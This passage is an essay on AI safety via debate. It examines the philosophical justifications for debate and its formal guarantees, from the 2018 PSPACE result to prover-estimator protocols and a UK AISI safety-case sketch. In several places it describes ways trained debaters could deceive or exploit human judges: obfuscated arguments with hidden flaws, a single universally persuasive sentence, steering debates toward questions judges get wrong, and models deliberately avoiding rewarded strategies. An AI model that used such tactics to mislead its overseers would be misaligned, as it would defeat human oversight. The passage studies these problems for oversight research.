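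Carlsmith illustrates the worry with "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines but can't explain why to the present Joe. He insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The present Joe can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something wonderful or gone badly wrong. Carlsmith is more inclined to trust a ghost of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time but isn't much cleverer than he is.

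A debate judge is an ordinary person, so debate doesn't need an idealised agent as strange as galaxy Joe. This is an improvement on coherent extrapolated volition, at least while the judge can follow the arguments. But the improvement comes from idealising the judge less, so more of the judge's existing prejudices and blind spots may survive.

### Does debate find the right answer or make it?

In Irving and Askell's account, debate estimates what people would say at reflective equilibrium, and reflective equilibrium is the procedure that determines the right answer. In Enoch's comparison, debate is the watch and reflective equilibrium is the time. Developers have a good reason to choose better judges or allow longer debates, since these may make the estimate more accurate. In Rawls's terms, debate is an imperfect procedure, like a criminal trial.

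Enoch's question then applies to reflective equilibrium. If reflective equilibrium is valuable because it leads people to moral truth, debate could match it perfectly and still give bad answers, because reflection itself might go wrong. If reflective equilibrium is what makes answers right, Irving and Askell need to explain why people should accept the result of this kind of reflection, with these biases removed, rather than some other kind. They leave this question open by using the word "suitably" in their definition of values. So debate inherits the dilemma from the standard it aims to meet.

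One could drop reflective equilibrium and say whatever wins the debate is right. That would make debate a pure procedure, like gambling. Gamblers can't complain about a fair loss, partly because they chose to play, but Eve didn't choose this judge or agree to these rules. Anyone who told her the verdict was right because a debate produced it would have to explain why the debate was fair to her, which would require substantive claims about fairness.

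Irving doesn't treat winning a debate as what makes an answer right either. He said on the podcast that debate would have failed if the winning debater used a black-sounding name on a résumé to frighten the judge. If winning made an answer right, this would be a failure only if the rules prohibited it.

Designers could also aim for a perfect procedure, like Rawls's cake-cutting, but it is much harder to show that debate always answers moral questions correctly than to show that cake-cutting always divides the cake fairly.

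Developers might prefer not to take sides on metaethics, as Irving and Askell do with objective goodness. They can start work that way, but they will eventually have to decide what to do when careful judges disagree. Suppose two judges hear the same debate about Eve, understand all of it and reach opposite verdicts. If there is an independent right answer, at least one judge is mistaken, and developers should look for the mistake, which more debate might help them find. If the judges' reflection is what makes an answer right, there may be no mistake to find. More debate could then be a waste of time, and developers have to choose whose verdict to use.

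### Can better information justify the procedure?

Sobel thinks Enoch has overlooked the obvious reason for idealising, which is that informed people know what they are choosing. He compares idealising to a careful test of which ice cream you like best. The testers might clean your palate between flavours and vary the order. These steps help you react to the ice cream itself and not to the taste of toothpaste, and they don't assume that one flavour is objectively best. Sobel also doubts that philosophers chose full information to get answers they already wanted, since nobody can know much about what a fully informed person would want.

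This defence works well for debates about holidays. The debaters supply the facts the judge needs, namely how hot Bali is and when the passport will arrive, and nobody has to assume that Bali is objectively better than Alaska.

It works less well for Eve. In the version where Alice and Bob agree on all the facts, the judge already understands both options and still has to decide how much an applicant's advantages should count. Sobel's argument is about what is good for the person who has the desires, although he believes it extends to reasons for action more generally. The judge is deciding what happens to someone else. Knowing exactly what the interview would mean to Eve doesn't settle whether she has a better claim to it than the other applicant.

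Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, repeating that philosophers who base moral facts on people's responses rarely count all of those responses, and that they must explain why they privilege some. A defender of debate would likewise have to explain why the judge's verdict after six statements counts and the one after two doesn't. Sobel's answer seems right when the extra statements contain relevant facts, but if they contain only another way of weighing the same facts, it is much less clear that the later verdict is better informed.

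But Enoch concedes, according to Sobel, that his argument doesn't defeat people who openly revise the ordinary idea of value. They can say that the usual idea of an independent moral truth is confused, and offer a workable replacement based on what people would want. Designers of debate could do the same, and Irving and Askell already take a step towards this by setting objective goodness aside. The designers could then no longer tell Eve that debate finds out what she deserves, and would have to persuade her that the replacement is good enough for making decisions about her.

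Another possible justification is that debate works well where people can check the answers. If it reliably settles questions about passports and physics, perhaps developers should trust it on moral questions too. Carlsmith considers a similar argument for reflective equilibrium, that it should use the standards of reasoning that succeed in science and mathematics. He objects that people trust these standards because they lead to truths. If there are no independent truths about value, success in physics doesn't explain why anyone should use the same standards in ethics. If there are such truths, debate's record on factual questions is some evidence that it would work on moral ones, but only to the extent that moral errors resemble factual ones.

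### Can a procedure have authority when its result is wrong?

The political philosopher David Estlund offers a way to rely on a procedure without proving that each result is correct. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he asks why a society shouldn't make decisions by tossing a coin. A coin toss is fair, so it would do as well as an election if fairness were all that mattered. Estlund concludes that voting must also be better than chance at reaching good decisions.

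On his view, which he calls epistemic proceduralism, a democratic decision has authority because it comes from a procedure that tends to get things right, as long as that claim about the procedure is acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. A mistaken decision can still have authority, much as a mistaken jury verdict can. On this view, an employer might be entitled to follow a debate's verdict about Eve even if it was wrong.

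This fits the first half of the dilemma well, because designers only need evidence that debate usually gives good answers and don't have to check every answer against the moral truth. Estlund also suggests that people can recognise some disasters, such as famine and genocide, without agreeing on a complete moral theory. A political system that is good at avoiding those disasters is probably reasonably good at other decisions too.

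Reasoning this way about debate is riskier. Trained debaters might behave well on obvious cases, where the judge would catch them misbehaving, and take advantage of the judge on difficult ones. If so, good verdicts about genocide wouldn't be strong evidence that verdicts about hiring would also be good.

Authority is a further problem. Estlund argues that knowing better than other people doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule them, and uses this to argue against government by experts. People who disagree with an election result at least had a vote, but when a company selects the judges for debate, most of the people affected have no say. Estlund's view could support a debate system that people had a reasonable opportunity to accept or reject, but it doesn't show that a wise judge is enough. Deciding which objections are "qualified" also requires a moral judgment that the debate can't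 supply in advance.

### Is a range of acceptable answers enough?

Perhaps designers don't need to find one correct form of reflection. Carlsmith points out that his possible ideal selves might disagree about many things but still agree that he shouldn't spend his resources on eating bricks or torturing cats. He could reasonably trust any of them over his present self on such questions. Similarly, two debate procedures might recommend different holiday destinations, and both might be fine.

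This seems to be the best reply to the second half of the dilemma, because designers would only have to justify ruling out the bad procedures. It also fits Irving's hopes, since he would be satisfied if debate worked for a broad class of tasks and left people to decide humanity's long-term future, with debaters pleading ignorance where people disagree too much or judge too unreliably.

But the designers still need values to specify which results are acceptable. A short list that rules out torture and extinction may be uncontroversial, but agreement becomes harder when a procedure threatens something that only some people care about. Someone unsure of their values might lose little by accepting any of several reasonable procedures, while someone with firm religious or moral convictions could lose what matters most to them if the result conflicts with those convictions, even if others find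 it acceptable.

Small differences can also add up when many people use the same system. One employer who values achievement more than overcoming disadvantage, or the reverse, has probably done nothing terrible. But if a company sells the same debate system to thousands of employers, the same preference could decide applications at all of them. Eve might be turned down for every job she applies for, even though each verdict alone was within the acceptable range.

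## What do the proofs about debate guarantee, and what do they assume about human judgment?

Unlike coherent extrapolated volition, debate has mathematical proofs behind it. Since 2018, researchers have proved for several versions of the game that honest debaters can win and that a judge with little time can settle very hard questions. These proofs don't show that debate gives good answers about values, because each of them uses the judge's own verdicts as the standard of what is correct. A proof that did show this would make the procedural defence much stronger.

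### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues borrow from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a judgment function H, an algorithm that takes a statement or a transcript as input and returns 1 for true or 0 for false. H has to be fast, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

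What such a judge can settle depends on how many turns the debaters take:

- With no debate, H answers the question q directly. It can handle only easy questions, which form the class P.
- With one debater, Alice makes a statement x, and the answer is yes if some x gets H to accept. This covers the class NP, questions whose answers are easy to check once someone has found them.
- With two debaters, Bob makes a reply y. The answer is yes if there is an x such that, for every y, H accepts. In symbols, ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.
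- With more turns, the formula grows longer in the same way. If the number of turns can grow in step with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE.

PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question, however long it takes. One such problem is finding perfect play in Go when the number of moves is limited.

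Counting primes shows why the judge needs to do so little work. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below some hundred-digit number. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong too, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat this until one number is left, after about 330 rounds. The judge only has to check Alice's addition and whether that last number is prime.

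The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a fast judge H so that optimal play solves the problem. Someone who already understands the problem chooses H to fit it. For example, a mathematician who knows what a prime is can choose an H that tests for primes. A human judge is given in advance rather than chosen to fit a problem, so debate solves whatever problem that judge's verdicts define.

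In the debate about Eve, for example, a judge who cares most about achievement might accept Alice's case for an interview whatever Bob says, which would make the correct answer yes. The correct answer would be no if the judge cared more about disadvantage and rejected every case Alice could make. The proofs apply equally to both judges, and each debate gives the correct answer, because "correct" means correct relative to H.

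The formula also shows how a single flaw in the judge can make every debate unreliable. Alice wins if some statement x persuades the judge whatever Bob replies, and x can be anything she is able to say. If one sentence would persuade the judge regardless of the question and Bob's reply, Alice can win every time by saying it, and the debate returns yes to every question.

Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. They think the theorem suggests that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' skill limits what debate can do. If human judges fall below that threshold, they write, how debate fails matters a great deal, because admitting ignorance is fine but successful lies "could be disastrous".

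### Debaters with limited computing power

In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which half is false, which may take more computation than real debaters can do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore examines what an honest debater can achieve with a realistic amount of computation.

The main example is an AI system that drafts laws and contracts, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Every passage has to be right, but experts can't read every draft that training produces. Suppose an expert could in principle check a contract through a long procedure of T steps. One debater writes out the whole procedure with its results, the other can object to a step, and the expert judges only the disputed part. The expert's work stays the same however long the contract is.

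The honest debater needs only somewhat more than T steps of computation (on the order of T log T in the simplest case) and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. This is a strong kind of equilibrium because honest play works whatever the opponent does. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras verified one of their main theorems in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, so any doubts should be about the assumptions.

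The proof assumes that human judgment works like an oracle, a black box that answers each query in a single step. In the contract example, "correctness is defined by human judgement". An extension of the proof covers judges whose answers vary, but it treats each answer as an independent random draw. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result averages out that variation. It wouldn't correct a prejudice that pushed every answer the same way.

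The debaters can also consult the oracle, which stands for what AI models have learned about how people judge. So an honest debater in this proof is one that correctly reports what the judge would say at each step. That means telling the truth when the step is about how long a passport takes and the judge can look it up, but predicting the judge's opinion when the step is about how much Eve's advantages should count.

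Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras say their result shows that a fixed amount of human judgment can verify a solution that extremely extensive human reflection could verify. This comes close to Irving's hope that debate could stand in for long reflection. But "reflection" here means a long series of queries to an oracle that doesn't change. Someone who spent a year thinking about fairness might answer the same small questions differently afterward, and the theorem doesn't cover that.

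### Flaws that nobody can find

A practical drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that a debater has to write out a complete argument that a person could check, which for a large piece of software would mean explaining every line in advance. Recursive debate avoids this because Alice breaks her claim into parts, Bob picks one to attack, and they never discuss the rest.

However, recursive debate is vulnerable to the tactic from Barnes's experiments, a long argument with a flaw that the honest side can't find. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with another example about prime numbers. Alice and Bob debate whether the product of two very large primes is itself prime. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors.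 Alice can claim that the number is prime, split the possible factors into ranges, and claim that each range contains no factors. Both debaters know that at least one of her claims about the ranges is false, but neither can tell which, so Bob has to guess.

Their solution, which first appeared in 2025, gives the debaters different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her case into a few subclaims.
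2. Bob, the estimator, says how probable each subclaim is.
3. Alice picks one subclaim to continue with, and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims. Alice earns points along the way if she correctly predicts how Bob's estimates will shift.
5. At the end, a human judges the last remaining claim, and the score depends on how far Bob's estimate was from that judgment.

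Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, he gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, and his estimate for it will be off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, he ends up off by about one point, and she gains almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob can do a limited amount of extra work to compute estimates that she can't reliably tell from the truth. This work increases steeply with the number of subclaims in each round, so each round can have only a few.

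This protection makes it harder for an honest Alice to win, because Bob can attack a sound argument by lowering every probability slightly. She can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, so that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing. Suppose that two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the question is whether most do. To reverse the answer, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4.

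When Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her case even if it is true. Dishonest arguments still lose on average, so the stability condition makes the protocol less useful but not unsafe. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the first version's definition of stability.

The guarantee is weaker than in doubly-efficient debate in two ways. First, it concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best response, so Bob's winning strategy may depend on hers. Second, it is an average over many questions, so Alice answers nearly all of them correctly, but the proof doesn't rule out a wrong answer to any particular one.

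### A guarantee for each question

Another protocol, published by Li and colleagues in 2026, removes both weaknesses. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random to pursue, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument.

Suppose Alice defends an assumption in a research project by saying that 66 of 99 published papers support it. If most of the papers don't, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has a better than one in four chance of finding a mistake by checking one of them at random. The protocol doesn't let her rest her argument on a claim that 50 of the 99 support it, because a single mistake could reverse the result and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

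If every step of a three-level argument has this structure, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false conclusion. Three hundred debates would have a more than 99% chance of exposing it, while checking every claim at the bottom level would take nearly a million checks. This guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect training to reach this kind of equilibrium more easily than a Stackelberg equilibrium.

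This proof requires everyone to agree at the start on a simple rule for combining the subclaims, such as "if most correct papers support the assumption, it is justified". That matters for questions about values, because people who disagree about Eve often disagree about how to combine her record and her advantages into a verdict.

The stability condition also makes some moral claims much easier to defend than others. "Most of the 99 people affected would benefit" can be stable, like the claim about papers, but "None of the 99 people affected would have their rights violated" can't be, because one mistake would overturn it. An honest Alice defending the second claim would need a far looser limit on sensitivity and many more debates. Someone who thinks rights matter more than total benefits could reasonably object that the condition makes their view harder to defend.

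Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better than theirs if its only information about human judgment comes from people's verdicts. A substantially better protocol would have to use some known structure in how people judge. Similar methods work extremely well in mathematics, where a verifier can look inside the computation it is checking. Li and colleagues think it implausible that these methods would carry over to people, because that would require being able to "read the code" of human judgment, but they leave open the possibility that a weaker assumption would help.

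This result shows what designers give up when they leave the judge's values unspecified. They could get more out of debate if they knew, for example, that a judge who favours achievement in one case will favour it in every similar case. But that is a claim about what the judge values, so designers who built it into the rules would be specifying part of the theory of values that debate was meant to make unnecessary.

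| Protocol | What the proof establishes | Equilibrium | How it models human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate, 2018 | Debate settles every PSPACE problem | Optimal play by unlimited debaters | A fast function chosen to fit the problem |
| Doubly-efficient debate, 2023 | The honest side wins with realistic computing power | Honest play works against any opponent | A black box, possibly with independent random variation |
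| Prover-estimator debate, 2025 | Answers are correct on nearly all questions that have stable arguments | Stackelberg, with Alice committing first | A black box |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | Answers are correct on each question that has a stable argument | Honesty is the best strategy for both sides | A black box |

None of these models allows for a judge who is consistently wrong. Li and colleagues define the correct answer to a claim at the bottom of the argument as the answer the oracle gives.

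### Good human input as a separate condition

Anyone who wants to deploy a system has to deal with the possibility that the judges are wrong. In 2025 the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a sketch of a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The use in this sketch is a company's AI agent doing AI research inside an offline data centre.

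Besides debate training, UK AISI's plan needs a solution to obfuscated arguments, exploration guarantees, and good human input. UK AISI uses "exploration guarantees" to mean evidence that the models aren't deliberately avoiding strategies that training would reward. Good human input means that the judges, or models that simulate them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they face.

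Good human input is a separate requirement from what the theorems prove. A hypothetical process M would put every branch of the tree of possible debates before a judge. M would take far too many resources to run, and debate is a shortcut to its answers. UK AISI then has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true. The theorems help with the first claim. The second depends on whether people's systematic errors are small, whether the simulated judges add errors of their own, and whether this form of argument leads to the truth at all.

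This form of argument might fail even with good judges, because a debater could define a word differently in different branches, and a judge who saw only one branch wouldn't notice. For example, a case for Eve might use "merit" to mean past achievement in one branch and future promise in another.

UK AISI suggests testing the judges with trial debates in subjects such as mathematics and comparing their verdicts with known answers. It notes that good results in mathematics may not carry over to questions without known answers, that people may have unnoticed biases, and that nobody knows how much systematic error is acceptable. UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case, and says that the argument as a whole isn't very strong with current techniques.

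The sketch also restricts the agent to research questions and excludes any "that involve (some notion of) value judgements". This restriction seems sensible, since UK AISI expects moral and emotional biases to matter less in AI research. But it means a detailed attempt to argue for debate's safety leaves out the questions the procedural defence is mainly about.

### When judges err in the same direction

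Random mistakes by judges tend to cancel out over many debates, but systematic errors don't, and debaters who train to win have a reason to look for them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause such errors in scalable oversight generally.

In the original debate paper, Irving and colleagues trained a judge to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole image then took turns revealing six pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge's accuracy was 59% with random pixels and 89% with debate. The judge's mistakes with random pixels were fairly scattered, while the lies that worked in debate clustered on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues think the likely cause was a rule that let debaters reveal only bright pixels, so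 the honest one couldn't point to a gap where an 8 would have a line.

Something similar could happen with much more capable systems. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that humans judge in systematically flawed ways. They argue that training on such tasks removes the mistakes reviewers catch and leaves the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. They add that debate may not solve this, because it has no good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence.

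Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a partial remedy. He assumes that judges are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may then label up to that fraction of questions unreliable and replace the judge's answer with his own whenever the debate needs a verdict on one of them. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on any small set of verdicts that might be wrong. Irving expects this to work for debaters with unlimited computing power and is less sure about realistic ones.

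It is hard to decide what ε should be a fraction of. If people get 1% of everyday questions wrong, trained debaters could steer every debate towards that 1%, and the judge would then be wrong every time. The UK AISI post points out that developers can observe which questions the debates lead to, but they would still have to assume that people answer those questions well.

Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how an experiment could establish ε when many of the questions have no known answers. One reply was that developers can sometimes get better answers by paying for more experts and more time. Another was that they could raise ε until the system stopped making progress, then lower it a little. The person who suggested this acknowledged that the method is based on what is competitive, not on what is safe.

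Another comment raised the opposite worry, that Bob's new power might be too great. Questions about how much disadvantage should count in hiring are a tiny fraction of all the questions people answer. If ε refers to that larger set, Bob could mark every question about disadvantage in hiring and answer it himself, and Alice could never win a case for Eve that relied on those questions.

Applying any of this to values raises a more basic problem, because an error rate requires a standard for what counts as an error. When the judge who favours achievement and the judge who favours overcoming disadvantage disagree about Eve, ε can't be estimated until someone decides whether either of them is mistaken.

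### Can debate take its input as given?

A defender of debate could reply that every method depends on its inputs, and that a calculator isn't faulty because someone types in the wrong numbers. RLHF and almost every other way of teaching a system what people want also rely on human judgment. On this view, the theorems need only show how debate can extend people's existing judgment to harder questions, and making that judgment good is a separate task.

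This is a good defence of the research. UK AISI states the condition openly, and it would be unreasonable to expect a theorem about computation to also prove that people have good judgment. Separating the two problems also lets psychologists study judges while mathematicians improve protocols.

The comparison with a calculator is less convincing as a defence of using debate in practice. Debaters influence which questions the judge has to answer, whereas a calculator doesn't influence which numbers you type. Training rewards debaters for finding questions that the judge will decide in their favour, so the quality of the judge's answers depends partly on the debate. Developers therefore can't assume that people will judge as well in a debate as they do when tested on ordinary questions.

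The reply also supports only part of the procedural defence. The theorems show that designers can determine the answers to a vast number of questions by choosing a judge and some rules, without writing down any of them. But designers who choose a different judge will get different answers, and the theorems give no reason to prefer either set. In Eve's case, taking the input as given means accepting one judge's view of achievement and disadvantage. That would be harmless if any reasonable judge would reach much the same verdict.

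## Does the "reasonable judge" already carry a set of values?

Suppose a city can pay for only one of two programmes. Programme P gives 100 well-off people 1 unit of benefit each, and programme Q gives 10 badly-off people 6 units each. The units measure how much better someone's life goes, so they already account for a poor person getting more out of the same amount of money. Alice argues for P and Bob for Q, and they agree on every fact.

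One judge adds up the benefits. P produces 100 units and Q produces 60, so Alice wins. Another judge thinks that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism, and counts benefits to the badly-off double. Q is then worth 120, so Bob wins. A judge picks Q if they weight benefits to the badly-off by more than 1⅔, and P if they use a lower weight.

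Alice can truthfully say that P produces 40 more units and helps ten times as many people. Bob can truthfully say that Q helps the people who need it most, and that each of them gains six times as much. Neither has a lie to expose, and the rules are the same for every judge, so the verdict depends only on who is judging. A system trained on the first judge's verdicts would learn to answer P, because opening with Q would have lost, while one trained on the second judge's verdicts would learn to answer Q. Users of the finished system might never notice that its answer depended on the judge.

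On the procedural defence, designers only need the judge to be reasonable. "Reasonable" could mean statistically normal, good at reasoning or morally decent. Lawyers have argued over these meanings for a long time, because many legal rules depend on what is reasonable. In a negligence case, for example, a jury may have to decide whether the defendant took as much care as a reasonable person would have.

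### Is a reasonable judge a normal one?

The vagueness of the legal standard may be deliberate. *The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) describes the legal philosopher John Gardner's view that the law uses "reasonable" to defer to considerations outside the law. A precise rule would give clearer guidance but would stop the jury from considering everything relevant. Debate's designers similarly defer to the judge. The legal scholar Caputo, in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, draws a similar parallel between courts and AI alignment. When rules and precedents support several outcomes, a court has to choose by appealing to something like justice or policy, which raises the question of whose values it should use.

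One way to limit the jury's discretion is to define reasonable behaviour as average behaviour. Few people defend this definition, since average people can be careless or cruel. It is also odd when taken literally. Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, quotes US Supreme Court justice Stephen Breyer, who pointed out that the statistically average person is a married, working, 35-year-old white woman with a high school degree.

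Tobia tested what ordinary people mean by "reasonable". He asked some participants for the average amount of something, others for the ideal amount and others for the reasonable amount. Their mean answers for how long criminal defendants wait for trial were 17 weeks for the average, 7 for the ideal and 10 for what is legally reasonable. Across three experiments, the reasonable amount tended to fall between the average and the ideal, and the two together predicted it better than either did alone. Tobia concludes that reasonableness depends partly on what people do and partly on what they should do.

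Tobia and colleagues then repeated the study with 2,351 people in ten countries. In nine of them, the typical reasonable amount lay between the average and the ideal, or matched one of them, on at least 85% of the questions. In India it did so on only 30%, no more often than expected by chance. The Indian answers were strange in other ways too. For example, the ideal percentage of bullied pupils was higher than the average percentage.

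The amounts varied a good deal between countries. Germans thought a landlord should give 48 hours' notice before entering a flat, while Americans thought 24 was enough. Brazilians would accept a doctor being 15 minutes late, but Lithuanians only 5. People in different countries can therefore share a concept of reasonableness and still apply it differently, because they start from different habits and ideals.

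The same could happen with P and Q, although these studies didn't ask how to share benefits between rich and poor. Suppose that people in two countries usually give everyone equal weight, but think it would be ideal to count the badly-off double in the first country and triple in the second. If the reasonable weight is halfway between the usual weight and the ideal one, it is 1.5 in the first country and 2 in the second. A reasonable judge then values Q at 90 in the first country and picks P, but values Q at 120 in the second and picks Q.

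Designers who want a normal judge therefore have to choose a population, and in doing so they also choose its habits and ideals. They can do this without writing down any weights. But they would need a reason to use one country's judges for a system that people use in both countries.

### Is a reasonable judge a good reasoner?

Perhaps "reasonable" should only mean that the judge can follow an argument, spot a contradiction and change their mind when they learn they were wrong. This sounds neutral, and it would exclude a judge who thinks that ten people gaining 6 units each makes 600. It would not exclude either judge of P and Q, because both can do arithmetic and follow everything Alice and Bob say.

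In a stricter version, from the school of legal thought called law and economics, reasonable care means taking every precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. A judge who applied this kind of cost-benefit reasoning to P and Q would probably add up the gains, regardless of who receives them, and pick P.

Ordinary people don't seem to decide what is reasonable by weighing costs and benefits. Tobia and colleagues report an experiment in which Christopher Jaeger asked 99 Americans to judge accident cases. He told some of them that 90% of people in the defendant's position would have taken a certain precaution, and others that only 10% would. He also varied whether the precaution was worth its cost. What other people would have done affected the verdicts, but the cost-benefit information didn't. The jury instructions mentioned "ordinary care", which may have encouraged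 participants to think about custom, though real jury instructions often use similar words.

Jaeger had first tried his materials on a small class of law and economics students, and nearly all of them applied a purely economic standard. Students who choose such a course may already think that way, so the training may not have changed them. Still, the result suggests that designers who recruit judges for their analytical training could unintentionally select for certain values too.

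The wording of the judge's instructions may also matter. TheScienceBreaker's *The reasonable irrationality principle* describes experiments in which people had $10 and could share it with an anonymous stranger. People favoured keeping more of the money when researchers asked what a rational person would do, and sharing it more fairly when they asked about a reasonable person. The difference appeared in both North America and Pakistan. These people weren't judging a debate, but telling judges to "be reasonable" might similarly lead them to give more weight to fairness than telling them to "be rational" would.

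### Is a reasonable judge a decent one?

Miller and Perry (2012), in *The Reasonable Person*, argue that a definition of reasonableness must rest on a moral commitment and can't be derived just from what people do or believe. That commitment might be to maximising welfare, equal freedom or an ethic of care, and they don't endorse any one of these. If they are right, designers who ask for a reasonable judge haven't fully specified what they want until they choose a commitment. Maximising welfare would favour P, while an ethic of care might well favour Q.

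Rawls's use of the word is less demanding. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he distinguishes being reasonable from being rational. Rational people pursue their own goals effectively, while reasonable people are also willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if others do. Reasonable people also accept that sincere and thoughtful people will disagree, partly because people who agree on which considerations matter can still weigh them differently.

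Rawls's sense of "reasonable" excludes a judge who picks P because their friends are among the 100, since the other side couldn't see those terms as fair. But the judge who adds benefits and the judge who counts some of them double can both be reasonable, since each can offer their weighting as a fair rule for everyone. Rawls expects reasonable people to disagree in this way. He used the idea to ask which political principles citizens with conflicting views could all accept, whereas debate's designers need someone whose verdict will decide the matter, including for people who reasonably disagree.

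If "reasonable" means competent and fair-minded, both judges qualify, and the definition doesn't determine whether the system answers P or Q. Designers could add enough to the definition to exclude one of the judges, but they would then be taking a side on how much the badly-off should count.

### When is a judge strong enough?

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell suggest a threshold model in which debate corrects strong judges and magnifies the faults of weak ones. They call the model "only intuition" and give two ways it could fail. There might be a wide middle range of judges for whom debate neither clearly works nor clearly fails. The threshold might also vary so much between questions that even very good judges fall below it on many of them.

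The model makes most sense when everyone agrees on what a fault is. For example, a judge who believes a false definition of a quantum computer is weaker than one who looks it up. The two judges of P and Q don't fit on the scale in this way. Debate would help both of them apply their own standards more accurately. Alice could tell the first judge about a group of beneficiaries that Bob had overlooked, and Bob could tell the second that some of the ten are even worse off than they seem. Both judges would be better informed, but they could disagree more than before. Debate would amplify their values along with their reasoning, and whether that is good depends on which of those values count as faults.

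The same difficulty affects attempts to remove biases. Tobia and colleagues describe a study in which mock jurors assessed therapists who had judged how dangerous a patient was. Of the jurors who learned that the patient had later become violent, 24% found the therapist negligent, compared with 6% of those who learned that there had been no violence. Some psychologists see a point in judging people by results, because punishing bad outcomes teaches people to be careful, even though it seems wrong to blame a therapist more for something that nobody could have known at the time.

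Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, asks what would be left of the ordinary idea of reasonableness if people removed such biases. He argues that an intermediate standard would remain, combining descriptive and prescriptive norms. If so, a judge without biases would still have values. Someone running a debiasing course would also have to decide which of a judge's habits were biases and which were values. The extra weight that one judge gives the badly-off could be a considered moral view or a distortion caused by pity, and the other judge's indifference to who benefits could be impartiality or a failure of sympathy.

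### Can developers find superjudges?

Irving and Askell hope that developers can find or train unusually good judges, whom they call "superjudges". The idea comes from Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which asked people to forecast world events. Some amateurs outperformed many professionals for years. Their skill came partly from methods that other people could learn. Even brief training in probability improved ordinary people's forecasts one to two years later.

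Forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, because the election takes place or the war breaks out. The judges already agree about what P and Q would each do, so events after the city chooses won't similarly show which option was better.

Irving and Askell recognise that nobody can measure whether a judge got the answer right when a question has no other source of truth. They want to use debate on such questions, because developers could train a system directly on the answers to any others. They therefore suggest starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge doesn't. For instance, two physicists who agree on an answer could debate it, with one assigned to lie. Developers could then see which judges catch the liar and look for a way to identify such judges in advance.

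Irving and Askell suggest filtering candidate judges by comparing their verdicts with those of other judges, people who had longer to think, or known experts. Ideally, developers could use a filter without knowing the right answers. But Irving and Askell admit that developers would still need right answers to test whether the filter worked, and that good filters may not exist. They also warn that a filter could introduce its own bias into the choice of judges.

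For moral questions, this makes the search for superjudges circular. Developers want good judges because they don't know the right moral answers, but they need right moral answers to check that they have found good judges. Each of the suggested filters shows the problem when applied to P and Q:

- **Agreement with other judges** would keep whichever view is more common. If most candidates add up benefits, the filter would reject the judge who counts some of them double.
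- **Agreement with people who had longer to think** would catch hasty mistakes, but each of the two judges could think for a month without changing their mind.
- **Agreement with experts** depends on the experts. In a survey of more than 600 American law professors, which Tobia and colleagues report, 84% thought that custom should inform what counts as reasonable, 70% thought that justice or fairness should, and 40% thought that efficiency should. A panel of experts who cared most about efficiency might choose different judges from a panel who cared most about fairness.

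Developers do know parts of some moral answers, such as that an applicant's race shouldn't affect a hiring decision. As in the résumé experiment, they could swap the ethnic groups in the city example and reject any judge whose verdict changed. This is a useful test for prejudice, and it relies on a value most people share. But both judges would pass it, since neither considers ethnicity.

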